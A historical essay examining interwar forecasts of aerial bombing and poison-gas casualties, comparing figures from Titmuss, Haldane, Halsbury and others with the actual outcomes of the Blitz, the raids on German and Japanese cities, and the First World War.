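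The official forecast of 1937 was lower, at 600,000 deaths. How much each part of the forecast contributed to its error can be estimated from the actual figures in two appendices to Titmuss's history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Britain in 1940 and 1941 | Forecast divided by outcome |
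|---|---|---|---|
| Tons dropped | 36,000 | 57,000 | 0.6 |
| Share falling on dense districts | all | about one-sixth | 6 |
| Deaths per ton in those districts | 16.7 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Deaths | 600,000 | 43,700 | 14 |

The planners' forecast of total tonnage was too low, but they expected the bombs to fall much faster than they did. They predicted 36,000 tons in 60 days, or 600 tons a day. Even if every bomb of 1940 and 1941 had fallen in the nine months of the Blitz, the average would have been about 210 tons a day. The worst month was September 1940, when 6,968 people died, according to *The Blitz*. Two months at that rate would have killed about 14,000 people, so the forecast of deaths over 60 days was more than 40 times too high.

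The one-sixth share of bombs falling on dense districts is inferred from the recorded deaths, assuming that those bombs killed 4.5 people per ton and the others killed nobody. The figure is rough, because some of the other bombs did kill people and because the tonnage includes incendiary bombs, while Titmuss's rate is for high explosive. It is plausible, though, because the London region received just 8,200 of the 57,000 tons. German bombers also attacked ports, airfields and factories, and often missed. Titmuss blamed the forecast's error chiefly on the exaggerated casualty rate. Judging by the table, the planners made an error at least as large by applying a rate from crowded London to every bomb.

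The tonnage is uncertain. The British government's totals for London agree closely, with 12,222 metric tons in Titmuss's appendix and 12,745 in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1946). But the German air force claimed to have dropped 2.7 times the British estimate in seven heavy raids. If its claims were right, each ton was even less deadly than Titmuss thought, and Germany dropped even more than the planners had expected.

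Some of the fall in deaths per ton resulted from preparations that the forecast had encouraged. Shelters spread people out and protected them from debris and bomb fragments. Children under 15 were hospitalized with air-raid injuries at about half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributed to evacuation. The forecast therefore looks exaggerated partly because it led people to protect themselves. But if the corrected figure of 38 for London in 1917–18 is used, all such changes together explain a difference of about two to one, while the forecast was wrong by fourteen to one. Titmuss also thought protection could account for only part of the difference.

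### The homeless

The planners greatly overestimated how many people air raids would kill and greatly underestimated how many they would make homeless. On average, a ton of high explosive dropped on London in the autumn of 1940 destroyed ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. It left 80 people temporarily homeless and 35 permanently homeless. About 35 people lost the use of their homes for each civilian killed, and some 2.25 million had lost the use of theirs by June 1941.

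Before the war, a government committee predicted that bombing would destroy at least 500,000 houses and badly damage one to two million in the first year. About 175,000 had been destroyed by May 1944, but the bombing had been much lighter than the committee assumed, and Titmuss concluded that the committee had underestimated the damage per ton of bombs. Officials paid even less attention to what would happen to the occupants. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, noted that the plans sent people with minor injuries back to homes that officials presumed would still be habitable. Medical planners were thinking about mass graves, and the local authorities who had to find beds, blankets and meals for healthy people were unprepared.

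Better research did not immediately make the forecasts accurate. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new data on bombs to forecast the effects of a raid by 500 aircraft on Coventry. A 1947 government publication claimed that the real raid that November had "exactly confirmed" their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss pointed out that only 330 aircraft took part and that they dropped half the number of bombs the two had assumed. If the damage did match the forecast, Bernal and Garwood must have underestimated how much each bomb would cause. Their forecast also left out the people who would lose their homes.

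Bombing also caused deaths that the multiplier did not include. Titmuss counted nearly 6,500 more accidental deaths among children and the elderly in the early years of the war than expected at peacetime rates. People fell in the blackout, babies suffocated in crowded shelters, and children drowned in the water tanks kept for firefighting.

### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

British and American bombers later inflicted on other countries much of what British planners had feared for Britain. By Corum's count, they aimed some 540,000 tons of bombs at German cities, about fifteen times the tonnage in the 60-day forecast. The historian Richard Overy, whose figures appear in Times Higher Education's *The Bombing War*, puts the German dead at 353,000, a little over half the British deaths that the Committee of Imperial Defence had expected in two months.

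But a few raids were far deadlier than the average. On the night of 27–28 July 1943, incendiary bombs started fires in the crowded working-class districts of Hamburg that merged into a firestorm, a single fire that draws in air at gale force. Heat and carbon monoxide killed people inside their shelters. Overy counts 18,474 deaths that night, about half the total for that summer's series of raids. At Dresden in February 1945, a firestorm killed up to 25,000 people, according to a commission of historians that the city appointed. That comes to about seven deaths per ton of bombs. The commission's figure is much lower than the 135,000 deaths that the writer David Irving claimed in the 1960s.

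The American raid on Tokyo on 9–10 March 1945 killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people by most estimates, with fewer than 1,700 tons of incendiaries. That is roughly 50 to 60 deaths per ton, at least three times the 16.7 in the British forecast. The Air Staff's figure covered only high explosive, and the official estimates left deaths from fire and gas to be added, without giving a number. Churchill had warned Parliament in 1934 that incendiaries would be the most dangerous form of attack, but London in 1940 had more brick and wider spaces than the wooden districts of Tokyo.

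Population density made much of the difference. Hewitt, in *Civil and inner city disasters*, found that 90 percent of Tokyo's civilian deaths occurred in inner wards that made up 7 percent of the city's area and had about 40,000 people per square kilometer. He also found that a small number of raids caused most of the deaths. Fourteen attacks on British cities, each lasting one or two nights, caused a quarter of the country's raid deaths but used only 3 percent of the aircraft Germany sent. When a few raids cause so many of the deaths, an average from sixteen raids depends heavily on whether one of the deadliest is included.

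Smaller places lost the largest shares of their populations. Hewitt lists 17,600 deaths from one night's bombing of Pforzheim, a German town of under 80,000 people. This contradicts Overy's remark, quoted in the same review, that no bombing before the atomic bomb killed a tenth of a city's population in a day.

Even so, none of the three large cities permanently stopped functioning. After the firestorm, Hamburg's authorities moved survivors into undamaged outer districts, and within two months the average number of people per room rose from 0.73 to 0.97. By 1950 the city had about 1.6 million inhabitants, close to its prewar 1.7 million. The population of Tokyo prefecture fell from 7.4 million in 1940 to 3.5 million in 1945, then passed 8 million by 1955. Dresden has never regained the 630,000 people it had in 1939, partly because of four decades of East German rule and emigration after 1990.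 National governments, undamaged farmland and, eventually, foreign aid helped these cities recover. Their recovery is good evidence against Baldwin's claim that bombing with the weapons of his day would wipe out European civilization, but weaker evidence about the effects of an attack that destroyed most of a country's cities at once.

### What belief in the forecast did

The forecast changed how people and governments acted long before any bombs fell. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when war over Czechoslovakia seemed close, hundreds of thousands of people left London, according to Holman's book *The Next War in the Air*. About a third of the population left Paris. In early September 1939 the British government moved nearly 1.5 million people, most of them schoolchildren and mothers with young children, out of the cities. Many had returned by Christmas because the bombers had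 not come.

A year before the heavy raids started, hospitals cleared their wards for the expected casualties and sent patients home, some of them untreated. According to Corum, the government planned for 750,000 beds but never needed more than 6,000 for air-raid casualties at one time. The Ministry of Health also sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939. Insurance companies had stopped covering war damage to property in 1936, and the Cabinet decided the following year that the state could not insure against air raids either.

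The fear also affected the armed forces. In *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980), the historian Uri Bialer found that ministers and officials largely shared the public's dread of bombing. By the start of 1937, the Committee of Imperial Defence expected Germany to attempt a knock-out blow in any future war. According to Airminded's 2005 summary of the book, the government put the RAF's needs before the army's, and even the army was expected to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on troops for the continent. Britain kept seeking an international agreement to limit bombing until 1939, although Germany showed less and less interest.

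Historians disagree about how far fear of air raids caused appeasement, the policy of meeting Hitler's demands to avoid war. At Munich, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Germany's annexation of the Czech borderlands, home to about three million German speakers. Bialer argues that years of warnings, together with Germany's apparent superiority in the air, left ministers thinking they had fewer choices. Churchill later wrote that they had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarreled with Hitler. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that Chamberlain acted out of concern for the rights of the German speakers, not from fear of air attack. Other historians stress the cost of rearmament and the danger of fighting Germany, Italy and Japan together. Peden reports in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* that six decades of debate have produced no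 consensus.

The documents Bialer used show that ministers repeatedly discussed the fear of bombing and spent money because of it, so it is hard to believe the fear had no effect. It is much harder to know whether they would have fought in 1938 without it, because they had several other reasons to avoid war, any of which might have been enough. Peden notes that the same government ordered the fighters that won the Battle of Britain. Fear of bombing may have encouraged concessions in 1938, but it was also one reason the government funded the defenses that proved the forecast wrong in 1940.

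The Air Ministry also concluded that a strong bomber force would deter Germany from attacking. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, traces the beginnings of deterrence theory to the years just after the First World War but finds no complete theory before the Second. A bomber force deters only a government that fears bombing, and the historian Donald Watt, whom Peden cites, thought Churchill was wrong to assume that the Germans feared it as much as the British did.

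## Forecasts of panic and social breakdown

Forecasters who predicted the end of civilization, rather than just a terrible war, often relied on a claim about how modern societies work. City dwellers depend on trains and ships to bring their food, on credit to pay for it, and on the police to keep order. A serious shock to one of these systems could stop the others and spread the damage far beyond the places where bombs fell. *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) traces this belief to politicians and officers before 1914 who were uneasy about what industry and city life were doing to their countries. Bloch had used a similar argument to predict that military deadlock would lead to famine and revolution. Later writers expected the collapse to take weeks if aircraft started it.

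### Wells's seven steps

One of the fullest versions is a novel by Wells (1908), in *The War in the Air*, published six years before he imagined atomic bombs. Wells wrote it in 1907, when the airplane was still "merely a rumour" to most people, as Wells recalled in a later preface. German airships attack New York, the other powers join in, and within five years no organized government is left. A chapter called "The Great Collapse" gives the steps:

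1. Battles and air raids destroy two navies and billions of pounds' worth of property in four great cities.
2. People realize how much the war will cost, sell their investments and hoard gold. Within a few weeks the only money in circulation is depreciated paper.
3. Trade and industry stop.
4. People without work cannot buy food. Famine reaches every working-class district in the world within three weeks of the start of the war.
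5. Within a month, every city is under emergency rule, and the authorities use firearms and executions to keep order.
6. The war continues because no authorities are able to meet and end it. Towns, rebels and robbers build their own copies of a flying machine nearly as simple as a motorcycle.
7. A plague called the Purple Death follows the famine, and the remaining governments break up.

Society collapses because people stop trusting money and then one another. Bombs do little of the damage directly. Only the great capitals and a few other centers have been physically destroyed, so when the hero walks from Cardiff to London, the houses, roads and power cables he passes are mostly intact.

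Some steps are weak. Industry stops within weeks, yet new fleets of airships keep appearing. Even a very simple flying machine needs an engine and fuel, and somebody has to make and deliver them. Events in the summer of 1914 tested the second step. As war approached, investors sold their shares, people hoarded gold, and the stock exchanges in London and New York closed for months. The British government extended a bank holiday, guaranteed commercial debts and issued small banknotes to replace gold coins, and trade continued. Wells foresaw the panic but did not allow for governments stopping it.

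### Douhet, Trenchard and the theory of crowds

The Italian general Giulio Douhet proposed winning wars by bombing cities, which he considered fragile. In an extract from his work printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he predicted that news of a bombed city would spread to others that might be next, and that no authority there could maintain order, public services or production. "A complete breakdown of the social structure" would follow, and people would rise up and demand peace.

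Douhet and Wells both assumed that cities would collapse under attack, but they disagreed about how this would affect the war. In Wells's novel, the collapse prolongs the war because nobody is left who can make peace. Douhet expected it to end the war quickly, so his forecast would be of a terrible war rather than the end of civilization. His forecast also required a government weak enough to give in to a crowd but strong enough to make its armed forces surrender.

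In Britain, Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, held a similar view. In his 1919 report on the bombing of Germany, he rated the effect on morale at twenty times the material effect, though nobody had measured this ratio. The French commander Marshal Foch also spoke of a "crushing moral effect" that might disarm a government. The historian James Pugh, whose book is reviewed in *Balloons to Drones*, thinks historians have credited too much of the airmen's early thinking to Trenchard.

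Theories of crowd behavior made these claims seem scientific. Edgar Jones's *Air raids and the crowd* (2016) describes the influence of the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued that people in a mixed crowd lose their judgment, and the British surgeon Wilfred Trotter. Trotter expected civilians in prolonged danger to become an "undisciplined civil mob" because they lacked soldiers' training and close ties. He also thought governments could prevent this by giving civilians something useful to do and reducing class divisions, but British planners paid more attention to his warning than to these proposals.

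### What officials and psychiatrists expected

In 1924 the British government's first committee on air raid precautions predicted that bombing would affect morale "out of all proportion" to the physical damage. According to *The Expected Consequences*, the committee thought the most likely cause of chaos was the "moral collapse" of the people who ran vital public services. Water, power and transport would fail even where no bombs had fallen if those people deserted.

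The committee's main evidence was the behavior of Londoners in the winter of 1917–18. Night after night, more than 100,000 people had sheltered in Underground stations, over 10,000 of them in a single station. On one night in February, as many as 300,000 did so. Perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft had sent them there. The committee also had reports from railways and factories on how raids, and rumors of raids, affected their workers. Titmuss questioned whether sheltering in the Underground was a sign of panic at all, since the authorities had provided hardly any other protection and a calm person who wanted to survive would have done the same.

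The fear of panic shaped plans for the next fifteen years. In 1931 a committee on evacuation wanted to prevent "a disorderly general flight" and suggested a police cordon around London. Churchill warned Parliament that the three or four million Londoners he expected to flee would have no food, shelter or sanitation (Hansard 1934). In the year before Munich, the head of the London police asked for 17,000 soldiers, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. The War Office told its commanders in April 1939 that they might have to deal with hungry crowds rushing soup kitchens in the suburbs. Even the evacuation of children began as "a military expedient" to stop the enemy from demoralizing the cities, according to *Preparations*, the next chapter of Titmuss's history.

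The psychiatrists were more pessimistic than the government. In October 1938, eighteen specialists sent the Ministry of Health a plan for treatment centers in bombed areas, 24-hour clinics on the edges of cities, and mobile teams. They suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss applied this ratio to the government's casualty estimates and calculated that there would be 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neuroses in the first six months.

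That total was the product of two uncertain figures. Even a correct ratio would have given far too many cases, because the forecast of physical casualties was many times too high. A ratio of three to one, applied to the actual wartime total of about 295,000 killed and injured, gives about 885,000 cases.

There was little evidence for the ratio. As Titmuss explains in *Argument of Strain*, psychiatrists had almost no experience of civilians under bombing, so they reasoned from soldiers of the First World War, and sometimes only from soldiers who had broken down. A sample of only those soldiers cannot show how many others went through the same shelling without breaking down. The psychiatrists also assumed that civilians would do worse than soldiers because civilians had no uniform, discipline or unit to support them.

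In May 1939, four months before Britain went to war, the Ministry of Health obtained information from Emilio Mira, professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, which had been through two years of air raids. He had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the civil war, and hysteria and severe anxiety were very rare. He was more concerned with injuries from reckless driving and the importance of sleep. Some British specialists had cited Spain in support of their forecasts. Mira's evidence covered only one city, but it was better than theirs because, unlike them, he had treated patients there during the bombing.

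### Illness, work and flight in the Blitz

The predicted wave of mental illness did not occur. During the raids of 1940–41, fewer people attended British hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses than before the raids. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker examined more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942. The doctors treating them had linked only about 3 percent to air raids.

Titmuss also gives figures that are weaker evidence. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its prewar average, but suicide had also fallen in neutral Sweden and Switzerland during the First World War. Convictions for drunkenness fell by a quarter, but many young men had left for the armed forces.

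Attendance at work is a better test of the fragile-society argument, because services fail if their workers stay away. Government researchers found that absence after a raid depended almost entirely on damage to people's homes. A worker whose home became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days of work.

For a night or two, some small towns suffered damage on the scale that planners had feared for London. *The Attack on the Ports and Provincial Cities*, another of Titmuss's chapters, describes Clydebank, a Scottish shipbuilding town of 47,000 people. Two nights of bombing in March 1941 left only seven of its nearly 12,000 houses undamaged and made about 35,000 people homeless. The number of people sleeping in the town fell to 2,000. Yet many shipyard workers turned up for work the next morning, and the vast majority were back after an average absence of 11 to 14 days, although some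 now lived thirty miles away.

Londoners did not behave as the 1924 committee had expected either. In November 1940 about 4 percent of the people in central London, some 130,000, slept in Underground stations. This was not many more than on an ordinary raid night in 1917–18, although the bombing was far heavier. Six in ten slept in their own homes. Greater London's population fell by about 914,000 between mid-1940 and mid-1941, well short of the three or four million Churchill had predicted. It had already fallen by 1.4 million in the summer and early autumn of 1939, before any bombs fell, and many of those people left in the official evacuation.

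### Flight from the ports and hidden illness

People in the smaller ports did leave in large numbers. After heavy raids on Plymouth in April 1941, at least 30,000 people walked or rode out of the city each evening and came back in the morning, and probably 50,000 did on one night. Some slept in barns, quarry tunnels and ditches. In Bootle, next to Liverpool, nearly a fifth of the population did the same for a few days. The government saw this "trekking" as a sign of failing morale and at first refused to provide for it. But most trekkers were looking for a night's sleep, and the government's own researchers found that those whose houses were not badly damaged missed no more work than people who slept at home.

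Secret reports from the time were less reassuring. The Ministry of Information's *Report on Conditions in Plymouth Following the Severe Raids* judged in early May that morale was good, but that people were exhausted and could not yet face another such attack with confidence. Its investigators thought even 6,000 trekkers a night was a high estimate by then. Another Ministry document on Plymouth mentions "a good deal of defeatist talk" and people asking what they had to lose. The heavy raids on Britain ended that month, so nobody knows how Plymouth would have managed under a longer campaign.

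Historians also disagree about how much distress the medical figures missed. Angus Calder, quoted by Jones, found evidence of "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in 1940, and Clive Ponting thought the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and censorship than to reality. In 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the survey organization Mass-Observation, told doctors they were overlooking people who had gone to bed and stayed there. Croft (2016) found that wartime doctors disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was, and that official policy helped create the story that it was rare.

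Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, reexamined the medical evidence and found little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably. They left open whether more people developed physical complaints with no clear physical cause, such as indigestion. They also noted that civilians had little to gain from going into a hospital, so admissions are an incomplete measure of distress. But the psychiatrists of 1938 had predicted that millions of acute cases would swamp the hospitals, and that forecast was wrong even if many people suffered at home without seeking treatment.

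The British evidence is also limited by the scale of the raids, which killed 0.3 percent of Londoners and 0.5 percent of the people of Plymouth and Coventry. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues attribute British resilience partly to Germany's inability to concentrate its bombing over a wide area. The later bombing of Germany and Japan was a harder test of the forecasts.

### Morale and output in Germany and Japan

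In late 1944 the American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a body of civilian and military investigators, to study what bombing had achieved. For its volume on civilians, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), interviewers questioned 3,711 Germans in 34 towns in the summer of 1945. Some of the towns had never been bombed, and the worst hit had received nearly 50,000 tons of bombs.

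Bombing badly damaged morale. People in bombed towns were more fearful, more distrustful of their leaders and more willing to surrender than people elsewhere. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. Germans questioned by their occupiers after the defeat may have exaggerated how early they gave up hope, but the investigators also used captured letters and the Nazi government's morale reports.

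Despair did not lead to revolt, however. It lowered productivity somewhat, but total war production kept rising until the autumn of 1944. The investigators attributed much of this to habits of obedience and to the secret police, who arrested about one adult in 1,200 for political or religious offenses in 1944. Douhet had assumed that people who wanted peace could force their government to make it.

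Heavier bombing also had diminishing effects on morale. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of similar size that had received far fewer bombs. This was partly because people with poor morale tended to leave after the first raids, so the comparison probably understates the harm.

The fragile-society argument was more accurate about the German economy. The most damaging attacks were on industries and services that other industries depended on, such as oil and transport. When bombing cut the railways, coal stopped reaching factories, and by early 1945 production was collapsing. But the collapse came in the sixth year of the war and required repeated attacks, because no single raid put an essential industry permanently out of action.

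In Japan, belief in victory collapsed within about a year. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated the share of people who expected defeat, or doubted that Japan could win, at five dates:

| Date | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| June 1944 | 2% |
| December 1944 | 10% |
| March 1945 | 19% |
| June 1945 | 46% |
| Just before the surrender in August 1945 | 68% |

More than half of those who had lost hope gave air raids, other than the atomic bombings, as the main reason. About 8.5 million people left the cities, more than twice the number Churchill had predicted for London. The share of working hours lost to absence, illness, air-raid alerts and idleness rose from 20 percent in 1944 to over 40 percent in July 1945, when industrial output was about 40 percent of its peak. The naval blockade also contributed to the fall in output, since it had already left refineries without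 oil and steel mills without ore.

Even so, the Japanese government kept control and public order survived. Japan is the nearest case to what Wells and Douhet described, with burned cities, hunger and mass flight all at once. The investigators thought most people would have faced death passively if the emperor had ordered them to continue the war. No uprising forced the leaders to surrender. Falling morale did help to end the war, because the leaders judged that they could no longer protect the population.

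### Why airmen went on believing it

Biddle argues that the belief persisted partly because it served the airmen's interests. The RAF had become a separate service only in 1918 and had to justify its existence, while American airmen wanted independence from the army. If bombing could quickly break an enemy society, a country needed an independent air force. She thinks most of the airmen were sincere but did not fully notice that their strong interests affected how they read evidence.

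Airmen also interpreted new information to fit what they already believed. Both air forces ran exercises under rules that favored the bombers. When the Spanish Civil War produced unwelcome results, airmen dismissed it as not a "first-class" war between major powers. Biddle adds that emotionally vivid experiences influence people more than memoranda and statistics do. An officer who remembered frightened crowds in 1917 might give little weight to statistics from Barcelona.

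Her explanation fits the psychiatrists less well, since they had no air force to defend. Titmuss thought the general dread of war around the time of Munich had affected them too. Churchill, at least, had changed his mind by 1941, when he warned the head of the RAF that Germany's military control and war industry might survive even if most of its towns became uninhabitable.

### A story as evidence

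A detailed scenario such as Wells's can improve an argument because it shows how one event is supposed to cause the next. It gives critics something more definite to examine than a bare statement that war would end civilization. A reader in 1908, for example, could have asked whether a government would really be helpless against a run on gold.

Detail can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break with or without one.

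The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability of a step if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Air raids wreck several great cities | 90% | 90% |
| Credit collapses | 80% | 72% |
| Trade and industry stop | 70% | 50% |
| Famine reaches the cities | 80% | 40% |
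| Governments lose control | 70% | 28% |
| Nobody can end the war | 60% | 17% |
| Society does not recover | 60% | 10% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole sequence has only about a 10 percent chance of happening. To raise that chance to 70 percent, a forecaster would need to be 95 percent sure of each step. Wells told his story as a history written afterward, so the reader never has to consider where events might have stopped. He also gave little space to successful repairs and relief. In Britain, rest centers, mobile canteens and evacuation made further breakdown less likely after each raid.

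The calculation gives the chance of only one route to collapse, and there may be others. Five independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would together give about a 41 percent chance of collapse, but a forecaster would need evidence for all five.

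## Forecasts of mass killing by poison gas

Forecasters who wrote about poison gas took roughly the amount that could kill one person and multiplied it by the population, without needing a chain of events like the one in Wells's novel. In December 1928 the Earl of Halsbury, a barrister who had helped plan the bombing of Germany in the First World War, told a peace meeting that 42 tons of gas could in theory kill everybody in London within twelve hours. *A Fearful Possibility* (1928), a cable report in the Otago Daily Times, identified the gas as mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Halsbury called 42 tons "a mere flea bite" compared with what aircraft could bring over the city in twelve hours.

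### The arithmetic of a lethal dose

This kind of calculation multiplies the estimated volume of air over a city, up to roughly the height of the houses, by the weight of poison that would make each cubic yard deadly. The result is the smallest amount of poison that could kill everyone in the city if it spread perfectly evenly and everyone stayed in it. A simpler version divides a stock of poison by the lethal dose and treats the answer as a number of deaths.

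Halsbury knew he was assuming the gas would be spread perfectly. *Gas Warfare*, which New Zealand's Evening Post took from the Daily Telegraph, gives a fuller account of the speech and includes his remark that the gas "would have to be spread out in every particle", a condition the cable left out.

He had explained an earlier version of the sum to the House of Lords that July, and Hansard (1928) records the steps. He began with phosgene, a gas used in the war, and said that just under 2,000 tons would make the air over central London lethal. He then turned to some newer irritant smokes. According to a War Office medical manual, people could not bear these for more than five minutes at what he took to be a fiftieth of the concentration he had assumed for phosgene:

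2,000 tons ÷ 50 = 40 tons.

The division is correct, but the 2,000 tons referred to a lethal concentration and the manual's figure to one that people find unbearable. Most soldiers poisoned by such smokes in the war had recovered within two days. Halsbury conceded that the victims would not necessarily die, yet he also said that one large bomb of the substance would kill every man, woman and child between Regent's Park and the Thames. The Auckland Star's *Gas Perils* (1933) reported him as writing that nobody could live more than five minutes after inhaling the smoke at the concentration in the manual. Either Halsbury or the reporter had treated an unbearable concentration as a lethal one.

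*The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the 40-ton figure to a different source, a military lecturer who had compared a gas cloud with a London fog, with many qualifications that later writers dropped. Halsbury's own calculations suggest that it came from the manual. In both accounts, the figure concerned a substance that seldom killed. The December figure of 42 tons was for a much larger area than the July figure of 40 tons, and the newspapers did not print Halsbury's calculations.

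Neither Lord Thomson, a former air minister, nor Lord Salisbury, answering for the government, questioned Halsbury's calculation. Thomson agreed with practically everything Halsbury had told the Lords, but thought that a strong British air force would deter an attack. Salisbury warned against alarming the public and said that scientific research might still produce better defenses.

Halsbury anticipated the objection that no attacker could spread gas with mathematical precision. He allowed for this by multiplying his estimate by ten, which still came to only 400 tons, but he had no evidence that ten was enough. SIPRI found that a small change in the weather, or an awkward target, could by itself raise the quantity needed ten or twenty times. Uneven spreading also wastes poison, because some people breathe far more than a lethal dose. People shut their windows, put on masks or leave, and many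 who breathe the gas survive.

The First World War shows how much these omissions matter. Armies used more than 100,000 tons of gas, which killed about 90,000 soldiers, according to DRK Hamburg's *Notizen zur Hamburger Rotkreuzgeschichte* (2022), a German Red Cross history. That is less than one death per ton. If about five million people lived in the area Halsbury described in December, his 42 tons would have had to kill about 120,000 people per ton. Soldiers had masks and stood farther apart than Londoners, and armies often used gas to disable men or deny them ground, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 100,000 to one.

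The forecasts can also be checked against an accident. On 20 May 1928 a tank in the port of Hamburg leaked roughly ten tons of phosgene, killing twelve people and sending 324 to the hospital. Halsbury told the Lords that Hamburg had been extremely fortunate, because the wind blew the gas away from the town and rain then fell. He was right, but his calculation did not account for wind or rain.

### Haldane's war records

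The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had attacked such calculations three years earlier. He had been an infantry officer, and in 1915 had breathed chlorine in a closed room to help test the army's first masks. In *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) described a calculation meant to show how easily aircraft could poison London. Someone had misplaced a decimal point, which made a length ten times too great. Because volume depends on the cube of length, the result was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and ten aircraft seemed enough for a task that would take ten thousand. Haldane added that most people who predicted disaster made no calculation at all.

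Haldane relied on casualty counts. Mustard gas had injured about 150,000 British soldiers, of whom fewer than 4,000, or roughly 1 in 40, died and about 700 more were left permanently unfit. Shells, by contrast, killed one man for every three they put out of action.

Haldane also compared a gas attack on London with a bombardment in March 1918, when the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into twenty square miles of the British front, an area about the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties. Fifty men died, all because they took off their masks too soon. Haldane guessed that Londoners with masks would have suffered ten times as many casualties. At the same death rate, about 500 of them would have died. He thought the same number of high-explosive shells would have killed tens of thousands, because explosives bring houses down on the people inside. A closed upstairs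 room keeps out most gas, and civilians can leave a contaminated district, whereas soldiers have to stay.

The disagreement becomes clearer if the forecast is split up:

deaths = people in the area × share who receive a harmful dose × share of those who die.

Halsbury in effect set both shares at 100 percent. Haldane's death rate of 1 in 40 is good evidence against assuming that everyone gassed would die, but it comes from fit young men who had masks and army doctors. In 1915 and 1916, clouds of other gases caused at least 20,000 casualties among British troops with poor masks or none, and at least a quarter of those casualties died. The death rate in a city without masks might have been closer to that.

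Haldane partly accepted this. He thought explosives would probably do more harm than gas even in a town without masks, but he thought there could be a "disaster of the very first magnitude" if London had none. He wanted the government to consider providing masks and teaching schoolchildren to use them.

### The rebuttal of 1929 and the interests on each side

An article of February 1929, reprinted in Technology Review's *Chemical Reaction* (2013), called it "patently absurd" to say that anyone could use enough gas to annihilate whole populations. It was responding to a Chicago chemist who believed the American government knew of an overwhelmingly deadly new gas. The article gave no figures and relied mainly on James Norris, who had directed American research on offensive gases during the war. Norris thought it improbable that anyone would discover deadlier gases, but he was wrong. German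 chemists found the first nerve gas within eight years. Halsbury had been right to tell his audience to expect an entirely new gas. However, a deadlier gas reduces only the dose in the calculation, and the attacker still has to get that dose to people.

Haldane and Norris both had reasons to stress the mildest casualty figures, though this does not make the figures wrong. Haldane subtitled his book "A Defence of Chemical Warfare" and argued that mustard gas would make wars shorter and less bloody. He wanted Britain to withdraw from the agreement against gas that the powers had signed in Washington in 1922, and the low death rate was central to his case. He also admitted that biochemists like him would become important if gas warfare returned. Norris was a consultant to Edgewood Arsenal, the US Army's center for gas weapons.

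Halsbury wanted to frighten people into action. He had already published a novel, *1944*, in which gas forty feet deep over London kills every living thing except flies (quoted in Airminded's *Flies and cockroaches*), and he used the same depth in his speech to the Lords. In February 1929, according to *Poison Gas Horrors* in the New Zealand Herald, he urged Londoners to panic now rather than wait for the attack. He told the Lords in July that reprisals were "poor consolation", but by December he was calling the threat of reprisals the only safeguard. The Hawera Star's editorial *Chemical Warfare* (1929) welcomed such warnings as "the very best class of peace propaganda".

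Much of the exaggeration had started with people who wanted more gas weapons. According to SIPRI, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service publicized a secret wartime poison after 1918 to win support for its work. Publicists then claimed that a dozen bombs of it might have wiped out the population of Berlin. Later evaluation found it about as potent as mustard gas. The campaign backfired. An American advisory committee at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 concluded that gas attacks on cities might destroy what civilization had gained over centuries, and called for a complete ban. Pacifists later used the same kind of claim to argue against war itself.

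### Why no air force gassed a European city

European governments took the danger seriously. Britain handed out thirty million gas masks during the Munich crisis of 1938, and by May 1939 it had enough for everyone except very small children. Yet no air force attacked a European city with gas in the Second World War.

One legal restraint was the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and several countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice it was largely a promise not to use gas first. The main European powers ratified it, but Japan and the United States did not until the 1970s.

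Many officers also thought the drawbacks of gas outweighed its usefulness. Its effect depended on the weather, and it burdened supply lines and contaminated ground that an army might need to cross. General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have slowed the rapid advances on which German plans depended. In 1939 none of the main powers had enough gas for a long campaign. SIPRI infers from indirect evidence that British officials did not expect gas to be more effective than explosives against cities, and masks made it even less attractive.

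By 1942 gas stocks were much larger, and fear of retaliation mattered more. That May, Churchill announced that Britain would use gas against military targets throughout Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. As the German air force weakened, Germany's leaders had less and less hope of answering such an attack.

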